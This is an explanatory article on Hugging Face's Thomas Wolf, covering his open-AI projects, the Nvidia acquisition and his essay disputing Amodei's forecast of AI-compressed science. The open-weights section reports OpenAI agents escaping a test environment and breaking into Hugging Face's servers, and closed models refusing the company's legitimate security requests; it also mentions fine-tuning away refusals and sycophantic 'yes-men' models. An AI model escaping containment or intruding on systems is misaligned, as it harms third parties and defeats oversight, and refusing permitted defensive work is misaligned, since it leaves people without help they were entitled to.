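# Thomas Wolf on AI progress and scientific discovery

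## Wolf's work at Hugging Face and his case for open AI, 2016 to 2026

Thomas Wolf is the chief science officer of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and data. He co-founded the company in New York in 2016 with Clément Delangue, its chief executive, and Julien Chaumond, its chief technology officer. He began his career in physics. After École Polytechnique in Paris, he studied how lasers interact with plasma at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, then wrote a doctorate on superconducting materials. By his own account in Panathenea's *Thomas Wolf*, a festival biography, he wanted a change from the slow pace of physics experiments. He took a law degree and advised companies on their patents at the firm Cabinet Plasseraud, according to AI Engineer's *Thom Wolf*, and the machine-learning startups among his clients drew him into the field. He also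 writes about the future of AI. In *The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, he disputed a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of science into a decade.

Most of Wolf's work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A company that builds an LLM can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or release it with open weights. Anyone can then download and run the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), even if the training data and code stay private. Open science means publishing the data, code, methods and results as well as any finished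 model. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many of them with open weights and little else. Wolf's projects have mostly tried for open science, which is harder and rarer.

### From a chatbot to a shared library

Hugging Face's first product was a chatbot app for teenagers. The founders published the model behind it and then turned the company into a machine learning platform. The decisive step came in late 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words blanked out of a text. Google had written BERT for TensorFlow, its own programming framework, but many academic researchers used PyTorch, a rival framework from Facebook. Wolf's team rewrote the network in PyTorch, converted Google's trained parameters to fit, and put the result online for free. They did this within a week, according to *Thomas Wolf*, a web page of personal notes.

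That code grew into the Transformers library, named after the transformer, the neural network design underneath BERT and nearly every LLM since. Wolf and colleagues described the library in 2020 in *Transformers: State-of-the-Art Natural Language Processing*. They built it to spare researchers tedious, time-consuming work. Each laboratory released its models with its own code, file format and way of splitting up text, so anyone who wanted to try a second model had to start again.

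The library divides every model into three parts. Suppose a researcher wants to sort film reviews into favorable and unfavorable. A tokenizer cuts each review into short pieces and gives each piece a number. The transformer turns those numbers into vectors that represent each piece in its context. A small final layer, called the "head", uses the vectors to classify the review. To find people's names in the reviews instead, the researcher keeps the first two parts and replaces the head. To try another laboratory's model, she changes the model's name in one line of code, and the library downloads the right parameters and the matching tokenizer.

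Prometheusroot's online profile, *Thomas Wolf*, credits this standard interface with making Hugging Face the "GitHub of AI", after the site where programmers share code. More than 5,000 research organizations use the company's tools, including Google Research, DeepMind and Apple, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Thomas Wolf*. This success also gave the company power that its founders may not have sought. A laboratory that wants its new model widely used needs Transformers to support it, and Hugging Face's staff decide what goes into Transformers.

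### BigScience and BLOOM

A common interface helps only with models that somebody has released. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, an LLM with 175 billion parameters, and offered access only through its own servers. Outside researchers could send it text and read the replies, but they could not examine the parameters or the training data. Hardly any university could afford to train a model of that size.

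Wolf's answer was BigScience, which Hugging Face launched in April 2021 with several other research groups. He initiated the project and served as its senior chair. He and the other organizers compared it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and its Large Hadron Collider. No single physics department can build a collider, so countries pool their money, and thousands of physicists share the machine and publish their results. The organizers thought a large language model had likewise become too expensive for one academic group to build, but would be useful to all of them once it existed.

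BigScience was a workshop that lasted about a year. More than 1,000 researchers from many disciplines took part, most of them as volunteers, according to TWIML AI's *Big Science and Embodied Learning at Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf* (2022). They split into working groups on questions such as where to find text, who holds rights over it, how to design the network and how to test it. French public research agencies gave the project time on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer near Paris. The group collected about 1.6 terabytes of training text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. From March to July 2022, it used 384 graphics processors to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3.

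BLOOM, whose training was spread over dozens of languages, trailed the best closed models of its day in English. Developers soon learned to get better results from much smaller networks, so it dated quickly as a product. Its value as open science has held up better, because the participants published the reasons for their choices along with the model, including how they picked the sources, what they tried in the design and what went wrong during training. The comparison with CERN holds less well for what came after. BigScience relied on volunteers and a grant of computer time and ended when the model was done, whereas CERN has a treaty, a permanent staff and a budget that member states renew every year.

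The organizers also worried about misuse, so they released BLOOM under a license that forbids a list of harmful applications. The license gives them grounds to sue someone who breaks its terms, but no technical means of detecting or stopping violations.

### FineWeb, Open-R1 and LeRobot

After BLOOM, Wolf's colleagues worked on the parts of AI development that companies had stopped describing, including training data. By 2024, developers who released open weights often said almost nothing about the text they had used. That year Hugging Face published FineWeb, a dataset of about 15 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) filtered from 96 snapshots of the public web. Wolf is the last-named author of the accompanying paper, a position customarily given to a senior member of the team. The team also published its code and the small models it had trained to test each filtering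 step.

Those tests illustrate how open science provides information that people can't get from a finished model's parameters. The FineWeb team found that removing duplicates within each web snapshot separately worked better than removing them across all snapshots. Removing them across all snapshots hardly improved the models trained on the data, even though the snapshots overlap heavily.

Open-R1 began in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed technical report but withheld its training data. Hugging Face's researchers set out to rebuild the missing parts in public, and released training code and about 220,000 mathematics problems with worked reasoning. Wolf's colleagues ran the project and, judging by his own writing, his part was to promote it.

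LeRobot, begun in 2024, extends the approach to robots. It offers code for training them, recordings of robots performing tasks, trained control models, and designs for cheap robot arms that hobbyists can build. Wolf has been one of its public advocates, and in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, he presented it as applying the Transformers library's community method to robotics. In April 2025 Hugging Face bought Pollen Robotics, a French maker of humanoid robots.

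### The argument for openness

Wolf made his fullest case for open AI on January 30, 2025, in a reply to Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", published that month. Amodei had argued that DeepSeek's cheap models fitted the usual trend of falling costs, that American laboratories were still ahead, and that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China. A podcast reading of Wolf's reply is titled *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*.

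Wolf found Amodei's essay "quite painful to read", though he admired Anthropic and used its model Claude for difficult coding. His first complaint was about evidence. DeepSeek had published a long report and a training cost of about $6 million. Amodei gave only a vague figure of a few tens of millions of dollars for Anthropic's own model, and cited internal test results that nobody outside the company could see. Wolf finished the essay less convinced of Anthropic's lead than when he started. His complaint is fair, because readers couldn't check Amodei's evidence, but it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about who was ahead.

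Wolf next argued against describing AI as a race between two countries. Talk of an arms race could have made sense if DeepSeek and Anthropic had both kept their models closed, he wrote, but anyone in the world could download DeepSeek's model and run it without sending data to China or relying on a Chinese server. "Open source knows no border both in its usage and its creation," he wrote. Developers in many countries had already put several hundred adaptations of the model on Hugging Face. On the day he posted, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the French company Mistral each released open models.

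I think Wolf only partly answered Amodei's argument, which was about chips. A downloaded model still needs hardware, and a country with millions of advanced chips can run far more copies of it, and train its successor sooner, than a country with a few thousand. A company that releases one open model is also not obliged to release the next. But Wolf was right that DeepSeek's release spread the technology well beyond China, and his prediction that many teams would soon publish open reasoning models came true within months.

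In the reply, Wolf also made an argument about resilience, which he thought people neglected. He asked readers to imagine that all internet traffic passed through one company's data centers, where a single failure would stop the world. He argued that AI is moving toward a similar position as people hand more of their daily tasks to AI assistants. Open models reduce the danger because many independent providers can run the same model, and people can run smaller ones on their own machines. He listed other advantages, such as shared training costs, privacy and control, but expected resilience to matter most in the long run.

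Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages or faults at the same time on September 3, 2026. Someone running a model on a laptop would have been able to keep working. The largest open models need hardware that few people own, so most of their users rent it from a provider, but they can switch providers and keep the same model.

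The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall or monitor them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can log requests, close a customer's account, repair a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Users can also train the copy a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer Eric Hartford openly did something similar with his Dolphin models by removing refusals from the training data. A mistaken release could also do more harm as models improve.

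Wolf did not address misuse in his reply to Amodei. When he called open source essential for safety, he meant safety from outages and from dependence on one supplier. Both sides are describing the same property, which is awkward for each of them. If no company can switch a model off, people can keep using it after a company fails, and also after it is found to help people build weapons.

Supporters of openness usually answer that attackers have other tools, and that defenders need models nobody can withhold from them. Hugging Face needed such a model in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into its servers. The company asked closed American models for help responding, but their safety features blocked the requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

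The episode is good evidence that blanket refusals can hurt defenders. It is weaker evidence for open weights, because a closed developer could also give verified security teams fuller access. But Hugging Face needed help that week and could only use the open model.

Meanwhile, the national framing that Wolf had called artificial became more prominent in Washington. Chinese laboratories released open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, that rivaled the leading American ones on benchmarks at much lower cost. Fortune (2026) described fears in the industry that officials would restrict open models. Delangue and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a July letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government to support such models. Nvidia says more than 200 companies and organizations backed it. The letter's title presents openness as a matter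 of national leadership, whereas Wolf had argued that openness makes national competition matter less.

### The sale to Nvidia

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the company's 2025 revenue of $150 million. Shareholders will receive roughly $11.9 billion, and employees who stay will receive up to $1 billion. Wolf wrote on X that in 2016 the founders, "a tiny team of scrappy underdogs", had not foreseen how far the field would grow or how much they could affect it.

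The year before, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. The founders wanted to protect the platform's independence, and the deal would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites. Delangue would not confirm the offer. He said that over the summer the founders became convinced that Nvidia was "the perfect home for us", and that its support would help the platform grow from 18 million users toward a goal of 100 million.

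In the announcement, Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open to models from every developer and to continue supporting rival clouds and chips. It also said that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face".

Hartford doubts that this will be enough. He told Forlini that the Transformers library is "the gatekeeper for model releases", and that it already leaned toward Nvidia simply because most people use Nvidia's chips. He expects Nvidia's ownership to give the staff a reason to favor its hardware, even without a conspiracy. He also complains that developers like him never earned anything from the models they shared on the site.

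The promise, as worded, doesn't rule out what he worries about. Nvidia could keep it while its engineers made new models run first and fastest on Nvidia chips. The models would still run on competitors' chips, but a few months later and a little more slowly, so most developers would choose Nvidia.

Nvidia's interests are closer to Wolf's on open models themselves. A comment in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) explains that if competition pushes down the price of models and cloud computing, more of the money in AI goes to chipmakers. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep Hugging Face full of free open-weight models, but not to help people run them on a competitor's processor. Some of those competitors will still profit from the sale, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had all invested in Hugging Face, as SiliconANGLE reported.

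The US Justice Department is also asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarized on October 28 in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. This is close to the danger Wolf described in 2025, that one company would control a point everyone has to go through. Open weights offer some protection, because a new owner cannot take back the copies people already hold, and developers can post most of those models elsewhere. But moving 18 million users and their habits would be much harder.

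As of December 4, 2026, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until then Hugging Face remains a separate company, with Wolf as its chief science officer.

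## The March 2025 essay and the claims it disputed

Wolf disputed a forecast that Amodei made in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how the world might improve if the development of AI goes well. Amodei described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology and mathematics to writing. It could use a computer as an office worker does, spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and direct laboratory equipment or the people who run it. Its developer could run millions of copies at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

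Dario Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His forecast covered the 5 to 10 years after its arrival, whenever that came. He expected biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He predicted reliable prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. He extended the forecast to neuroscience and mental illness. He was less confident about economic growth in poor countries, and saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor peace or democracy.

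Amodei based his numbers on the view that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of them are tools, such as better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, it would make in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise take people 50 to 100. He thought that rate plausible because the same few scientists tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also argued that many of the discoveries could have come years sooner and that most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

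Amodei did not think intelligence could remove every delay. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Clinical trials, laws and people's habits cause further delays. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster, and nobody can break the laws of physics. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of this, but in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) he predicted slower progress because he thought human failings, institutions and laws would hold it back more than Amodei allowed.

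In January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that such AI might be only one to two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### What Wolf took Amodei to be claiming

*Machines of Loving Grace* amazed Wolf when he first read it, but when he reread it a few days later, much of it struck him as wishful thinking. His summary of the essay differs from what Amodei wrote. In Wolf's version, a "country of Einsteins" arrives within a year or two and makes all the scientific discoveries of the 21st century in 5 to 10 years. Amodei wrote "geniuses", left the date open, and applied his forecast to biology, medicine and neuroscience.

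The change matters because Einstein is an odd model for the discoveries Amodei had in mind. Einstein changed the basic assumptions of physics, whereas Amodei's list consists mostly of instruments and techniques and ends with a few conceptual insights, such as the germ theory of disease. An AI could invent a much better microscope without overturning anything biologists believe. Even if Wolf is right that no artificial Einstein is coming, much of Amodei's compressed century could still happen.

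Wolf accepts an important premise of the claims he disputes, that rare breakthroughs account for most scientific progress. He puts them at one or two a year, says they usually win Nobel Prizes eventually, and calls the rest "mostly noise". On that view, an AI that solved millions of routine problems but never made a breakthrough would hardly speed up science.

### Good students and good researchers

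Wolf began his case with his own education. He came from a small village, got top marks all the way to École Polytechnique and won a place at MIT for a PhD. He could tell where a professor was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, though, he found he was a "pretty average, underwhelming, mediocre researcher". Colleagues had interesting ideas, while he could only come up with minor variations on what he had read. He also found it hard to doubt what he had learned, and came to suspect that being good at school was part of the reason.

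He generalized from this, arguing that people are wrong to imagine Newton or Einstein as a top student with the same abilities scaled up. In his view, a student answers questions that other people have chosen, while a great scientist chooses the question and may have to reject what every textbook teaches to ask it. Wolf's example was Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun against the accepted knowledge of his day or, in machine learning terms, "despite all his training dataset".

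Wolf's personal story is a reason to think that success at school isn't enough for research, but it gives little reason to think that such success gets in the way. His colleagues had presumably done well in exams too, or they wouldn't have been doing doctorates. Among people who all have excellent marks, something other than marks will separate the good researchers from the average ones.

### Tests with known answers

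Wolf then applied the distinction to AI. He named two benchmarks that developers were using to measure progress, both made up of hard questions with settled answers. One is *Humanity's Last Exam*, for which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. They first tested each question on leading LLMs and discarded it if the models answered correctly. Every remaining question has a single, unambiguous answer that a program can mark. The other, FrontierMath, is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and models solved fewer than 2% of them when it appeared. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

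Wolf described these as exactly the kind of exam at which he used to excel. Phan and colleagues, who made one of them, wrote that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on "closed-ended academic questions", and made no claim about original research. Such questions are practical for benchmark designers because they are easy to mark and the results leave little to argue over. They are still difficult to write. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI has also built a separate benchmark of unsolved problems.

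A test that doesn't measure originality can't show that a model lacks it, so the benchmarks alone don't establish Wolf's conclusion. His argument about incentives is stronger. Developers improve what they measure, and they were measuring correct answers and helpfulness. Those measures make sense for a company selling an assistant, but Wolf saw nothing in them that would reward a model for telling its users that the experts might be wrong. He concluded that the industry was building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries".

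Wolf's phrase for the result, "yes-men on servers", conflates two faults: agreeing with the user and agreeing with established knowledge. These can conflict. A chatbot that flatters its users may well tell an amateur physicist that he has refuted Einstein, contrary to accepted physics. Training a model to contradict its users more often would fix the flattery but might make the model more orthodox. Wolf did not explain in the essay how training produces either fault. A few months later, he offered an explanation for conformity, based on the way LLMs predict the next word.

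### Manifold filling

Wolf used the term "manifold filling" for what he thought LLMs were doing with their knowledge. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Machine learning researchers often imagine data as points scattered over such a surface. A model that has learned the surface can fill in the places between the points. For instance, a model trained on data about how an alloy behaves with 10% and 20% nickel can make a good estimate for 15%. In Wolf's picture, human knowledge is the surface, and LLMs fill its gaps, but a paradigm shift requires leaving it.

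The picture is hard to apply because nobody can draw the surface. When a model produces a surprising result, people can disagree about whether it made a leap or filled a wide gap. Wolf's own usage is unsettled. He wrote that LLMs, with all of humanity's knowledge in memory, had not generated any new knowledge "by connecting previously unrelated facts", and he treated such connections as real breakthroughs. Yet joining two known facts sounds a lot like filling the space between them. Presumably he meant facts so far apart that nobody had thought of them as belonging to one surface. In that case, the difference between filling and leaping is distance, and he gave no way to measure it.

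Wolf and Amodei also come closest to disagreeing directly here. Amodei thought that scientists could make hundreds of discoveries if they were "smarter and better at making connections" across what biologists already know. He expected AI to be very good at that.

Wolf expected models to be yes-men "if we just continue on current trends", and wrote that they would not bring scientific revolutions until developers found a way to reward them for questioning what they know. VentureBeat described the essay as arguing that today's systems are "fundamentally incapable" of scientific revolutions, and linked it to a dispute over whether developers need new designs. But Wolf asked only for different incentives and better tests, and didn't claim that LLMs were the wrong design.

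Amodei's forecast is also conditional. He assumed a model that surpasses Nobel laureates, then asked how fast science would progress. Wolf mostly doubted that current methods would produce such a model, so both could be right. They disagree about Amodei's side remarks that powerful AI would probably resemble today's LLMs and could come soon.

### Einstein's exam and the history of CRISPR

Wolf supported his argument with stories from the history of science, some of which need correcting. He wrote that Einstein failed his first attempt at the entrance exam for ETH, the technical university in Zurich. This is true, but Einstein was sixteen when he took it in October 1895. He was two years under the normal age and had no school-leaving certificate, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *ETH Entrance Examination and Aargau Kantonsschule*.

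Einstein apparently failed the exam because of its general part, which included literature, political history and German. The Einstein Papers Project notes that he must have done well in the scientific part, because the physics professor invited him to attend his lectures, which failed candidates normally couldn't do. The project's *Chronology* records that he had taught himself the principles of calculus by then.

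Other parts of Einstein's life support Wolf's argument better. He left his Munich school without a certificate after repeated trouble with authoritarian teachers, according to the Einstein Website, a biographical site. At ETH, he realized that he could never be an outstanding student, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Einstein Exhibit*. He spent his time in the library or the laboratory and relied on a friend's lecture notes. He was a bad pupil despite being very good at physics, which fits Wolf's complaint about obedience. It doesn't fit Wolf's closing plea for "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed" if he meant that the student should know less.

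Special relativity is also a mixed example. Einstein defied common sense by assuming that light has the same speed for every observer, but he was trying to resolve a conflict physicists already knew about, between the equations of electromagnetism and Newton's mechanics. Because his startling idea answered an existing question, Wolf's distinction between answering questions and asking them looks less firm.

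The CRISPR story has a more serious error. CRISPR is a pattern of repeated DNA sequences in bacteria, with other short pieces of DNA between the repeats. Wolf wrote that biologists generally considered it an immune system from the 1980s until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes, 25 years after its discovery. He probably took this from Amodei, who wrote that scientists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it.

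Researchers reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987 without knowing what they did. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2020* (2020), their function stayed obscure until 2005, when researchers noticed that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria. A 2007 experiment confirmed that the system provides immunity. Bacteria that survived a virus had stored bits of its DNA, and they lost their resistance when the researchers deleted those bits. In 2012, Charpentier and Doudna showed that they could program the system to cut DNA at a place they chose. So biologists took about five years, not 25, to get from a confirmed immune system to a programmable tool.

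The idea of repurposing CRISPR predates 2012. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer had suggested in 2008 that it could be a powerful tool outside bacteria, according to the Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline*. The Broad Institute fought the University of California over CRISPR patents, so it has a motive to spread the credit, but the Swedish academy also describes a long chain of experiments. Charpentier and Doudna's first attempt, in which they gave the cutting protein, Cas9, a guide molecule that matched the target DNA, didn't work. Cas9 cut the DNA only when they added a second molecule, which Charpentier's group had found the year before. They needed the laboratory result to learn this, and boldness would not have been enough.

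The correction weakens Amodei's argument at least as much. He offered CRISPR as a discovery that smarter people could have made years earlier. With the correct dates, it looks more like an example of a limit he had conceded, that each experiment depends on the one before it.

The same story includes a better example for Wolf's argument. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica had worked on the repeats for more than a decade, while other researchers proposed that the genes beside them repaired DNA. Then he asked whether the whole system might be a defense that recognizes attackers by their DNA. According to Nautilus' *The Unbearable Weirdness of CRISPR*, nobody had seen an adaptive immune system in a microbe "or even looked for" one. Mojica's question is very close to the kind Wolf says AI does not ask. But it began with a match between DNA sequences, which a computer can find, and other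 groups independently found similar matches at about the same time.

Wolf's main claim still holds after these corrections, because answering set questions and finding good new ones are different skills. The history gives less support to his picture of a lone doubter whose question accounts for most of a discovery. He also chose only doubters who turned out to be right, though many people have asked whether all the experts are wrong, and the experts were usually right. If a model challenged everything, its few good questions would be hard to find among thousands of bad ones, so it would need the judgment to tell which accepted beliefs are worth challenging.

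### A test for new questions

Wolf added two postscripts. In the first, he sketched a benchmark for the abilities he found missing. It would test whether a model could challenge its own training data, pursue bold counterfactual ideas, make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. A tester would choose a recent discovery that the model could not have read about, ideally a modern equivalent of special relativity, and see whether the model began to ask the right questions without having the answer or the concepts behind it.

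For CRISPR, this would mean giving a model trained only on text from before 2005 the repeats and the DNA between them, and checking whether its output suggested a link to viruses. Wolf acknowledged that this kind of test is difficult because developers train most models on virtually everything people have written. A tester has to use a discovery too recent to be in the training data, or train a model specially on older text.

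Scoring would also be hard. A model that listed a hundred possible functions for the repeats would probably include immunity, so the tester would have to count the 99 misses or make the model choose which idea to pursue. And some discoveries matter because of a question that nobody recognized as the right one until years later. Wolf called the design of such a test "an open question" and invited suggestions. Researchers have since tried to build versions of the test.

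### Move 37

In the second postscript, Wolf answered people who thought AI had already shown this kind of originality. Their favorite example came from Go, a board game where two players surround territory with stones. On March 10, 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of play professionals had learned to avoid there. According to the web page *Move 37*, the odds of a human choosing it were about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. People now use "Move 37" to mean an effective idea from an AI that no human would consider, a usage discussed in the LessWrong post *What was so great about Move 37*.

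Wolf found the move impressive but thought it was still "a straight-A student answer". The rules of Go already fixed the board, the legal moves and what counts as winning, and AlphaGo found an excellent way to win. In his view, the equivalent of an Einstein-level breakthrough would be to invent Go, by searching through possible rules for a game more compelling than any that exists. Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated the comparison in June 2025, likening the invention of the game to asking truly original questions in science.

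He applied the same reasoning to mathematics. He was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce at least one formal proof that people would consider much more elegant than the work of the best mathematicians, but he would not count it as a paradigm shift. In mathematics, he reserved that term for work like finding a link between unrelated fields and opening a fruitful new area of research, the sort that wins a Fields Medal.

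Wolf deserves credit for stating this exception before an AI had produced such a proof. But the postscript sets a higher standard than the essay, where he wrote that paradigm shifts came once or twice a year and counted finding a new use for a known bacterial system as one. Inventing Go would be much harder. An AI discovery on the scale of CRISPR would refute the essay's original argument, but a defender could still say that it fell short of Einstein's work.

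### Claims that later events can check

Wolf gave few dates, and "soon" and "current trends" leave room for argument. His main claims are still specific enough to compare with what happened afterward:

- As of March 2025, LLMs had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts.
- AI will soon produce at least one formal proof that people consider much more elegant than those of the best mathematicians.
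- Models that get better at answering questions with known answers will not, for that reason alone, get better at asking original ones.
- If developers go on training and testing models as they did in early 2025, AI will not produce a paradigm shift, such as a fruitful new area of mathematics that connects unrelated fields.
- On the same condition, AI will not compress a century of discovery into 5 to 10 years. Amodei's forecast covers biology and medicine, and his clock starts only when powerful AI arrives.

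## Replies to the essay and Wolf's later statements in 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz gave one of the first detailed replies to Wolf in *AI #107* (2025), an issue of his weekly newsletter. He had seen many arguments like Wolf's, which hold that science won't speed up much because it depends on something LLMs can't supply. Usually that is physical experiments or regulatory approval, but for Wolf it was unique insight. Mowshowitz agreed that LLMs were relatively weak at this, but pointed out that even the best scientists spend most of their time on other things, so they would have more time for insight if AI took over that work.

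The gain depends on how much of a scientist's time goes to insight. If insight takes 10% of her working hours and AI does everything else instantly, she could finish ten times as many projects, which is the rate Amodei's forecast requires. If insight takes half of her hours, the same AI only doubles her output. The calculation also holds only if more hours bring more ideas. Wolf's memory of his doctorate suggests otherwise, since he described "constantly hitting a wall" rather than running out of time.

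Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, speculated that about 90% of mathematical research is routine work that combines existing theorems, and that AI would be highly useful for this part by the end of 2025, as Mowshowitz reported in the same issue. Wolf remarked that Litt's thread matched his essay. Both men separate a large routine part of research from a small original part, but Litt places more of it within AI's reach. Wolf had treated connections between unrelated facts as breakthroughs, whereas Litt counts combining existing theorems as routine, and someone who knows thousands of obscure theorems can find many such connections that way. Litt's 90% is also a share of the research rather than of the hours spent on it, and Mowshowitz joked that the remaining 10% could then take up "the other 90% of the time".

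### Whether different training would help

Mowshowitz also reinterpreted Wolf's life story. He guessed that Wolf could have been a great researcher, but that school had rewarded him for guessing "the teacher's password", meaning the answer the teacher wanted to hear. LLMs, he wrote, guess the user's password for much the same reason, because their training treats approval as what users want. On this view, developers could train the habit out without making the models bad students. Mowshowitz expected this to become so cheap within a few years that Stanford graduate students could do it in a weekend.

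Mowshowitz and Wolf nearly agree about the cause but disagree about how hard it is to fix. Mowshowitz is probably right about the cost of the computing, but the students would also need to know what to reward. Teaching a model when to disagree with experts requires examples of experts being wrong. At Wolf's rate of one or two paradigm shifts a year, the 20th century provides only 100 to 200 examples, and their outcomes are already in the model's training data. There are far more examples of smaller questions that proved fruitful, but using them requires a way to measure fruitfulness. Citation counts are the obvious measure, but they are also high for fashionable topics.

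In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler mostly sided with Wolf. He saw LLMs as almost the ultimate case of "group think", since they learn from more or less the whole internet. He wrote that breakthroughs often come from people who seem crazy at the time and persist without any natural incentive. He wondered whether developers might give contrarian opinions more weight. He also asked whether a system might need hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make up, in order to think, though he said the question was beyond his expertise.

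Hallucinations show that a model can produce statements nobody has written before, but most of them are very conventional. When a chatbot invents a reference, it gives a plausible title and journal, and the name of someone who works in the field. It fills the gap with what would normally be there, which is closer to Wolf's manifold filling than to what Copernicus did.

### Current systems and future ones

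A more general objection is that Amodei forecast what future systems would do, while Wolf described the ones he could use in early 2025. Such descriptions go out of date quickly, and mathematics is a good example.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the same month as Wolf's essay, supported his complaint about exams. OpenAI had reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath's problems when it could run code. The writer, a former silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tried the model on high-school competition problems and found it somewhat worse than he had been in ninth grade. As far as he knew, it couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem. He suspected that the format explained much of the gap, since Olympiad problems require proofs, while FrontierMath's answers have to be numbers or similar expressions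 that a program can mark. He had learned from choosing competition problems that creative ones are surprisingly hard to write in that format. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public version could.

Four months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. A fair description of the models in March was therefore badly out of date by July, although Olympiad contestants also answer questions that other people have chosen. Litt called the models' progress amazing but warned against reading too much into it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that competitors spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and "unclear rewards" among the likely obstacles to autonomous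 research.

Wolf had guarded against this objection with his condition, "if we just continue on current trends". Whether he and Amodei disagreed depends on which trends he meant. If he meant bigger models with the same training and tests, they could both be right, because nobody expected developers to keep their methods unchanged. If the trends include developers' habit of finding a weakness and training models to fix it, Wolf was predicting that this habit would never produce originality. That prediction would conflict with Amodei's view, and the essay offers little support for it. Wolf's interviews later in 2025 suggest the first meaning, since he kept criticizing the current models and naming what they lacked.

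The remaining dispute is about how hard the missing part will be. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a position between Wolf's and Amodei's in a later debate with Amodei, transcribed in Versolexis' *Full discussion Google's Demis Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei debate*. He agreed with Wolf that coming up with the question or the theory is much harder than solving an existing problem, and called it "the highest level of scientific creativity". But he thought AI would eventually be able to do it, after perhaps "one or two missing ingredients". Amodei's timetable could still hold if those ingredients turn up in the ordinary course of development, but not if each one takes a decade to find.

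OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disputed even Wolf's description of current systems. In April 2025 he said that top scientists were telling the company that its new models, o3 and o4-mini, "produce legitimately good and useful novel ideas". He didn't name the scientists, and his company sells the models. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned that experts may struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. This problem is worse for Wolf's claims than for most, because a useful new idea can contradict his remark that LLMs had produced no new knowledge and still fall far short of a paradigm shift.

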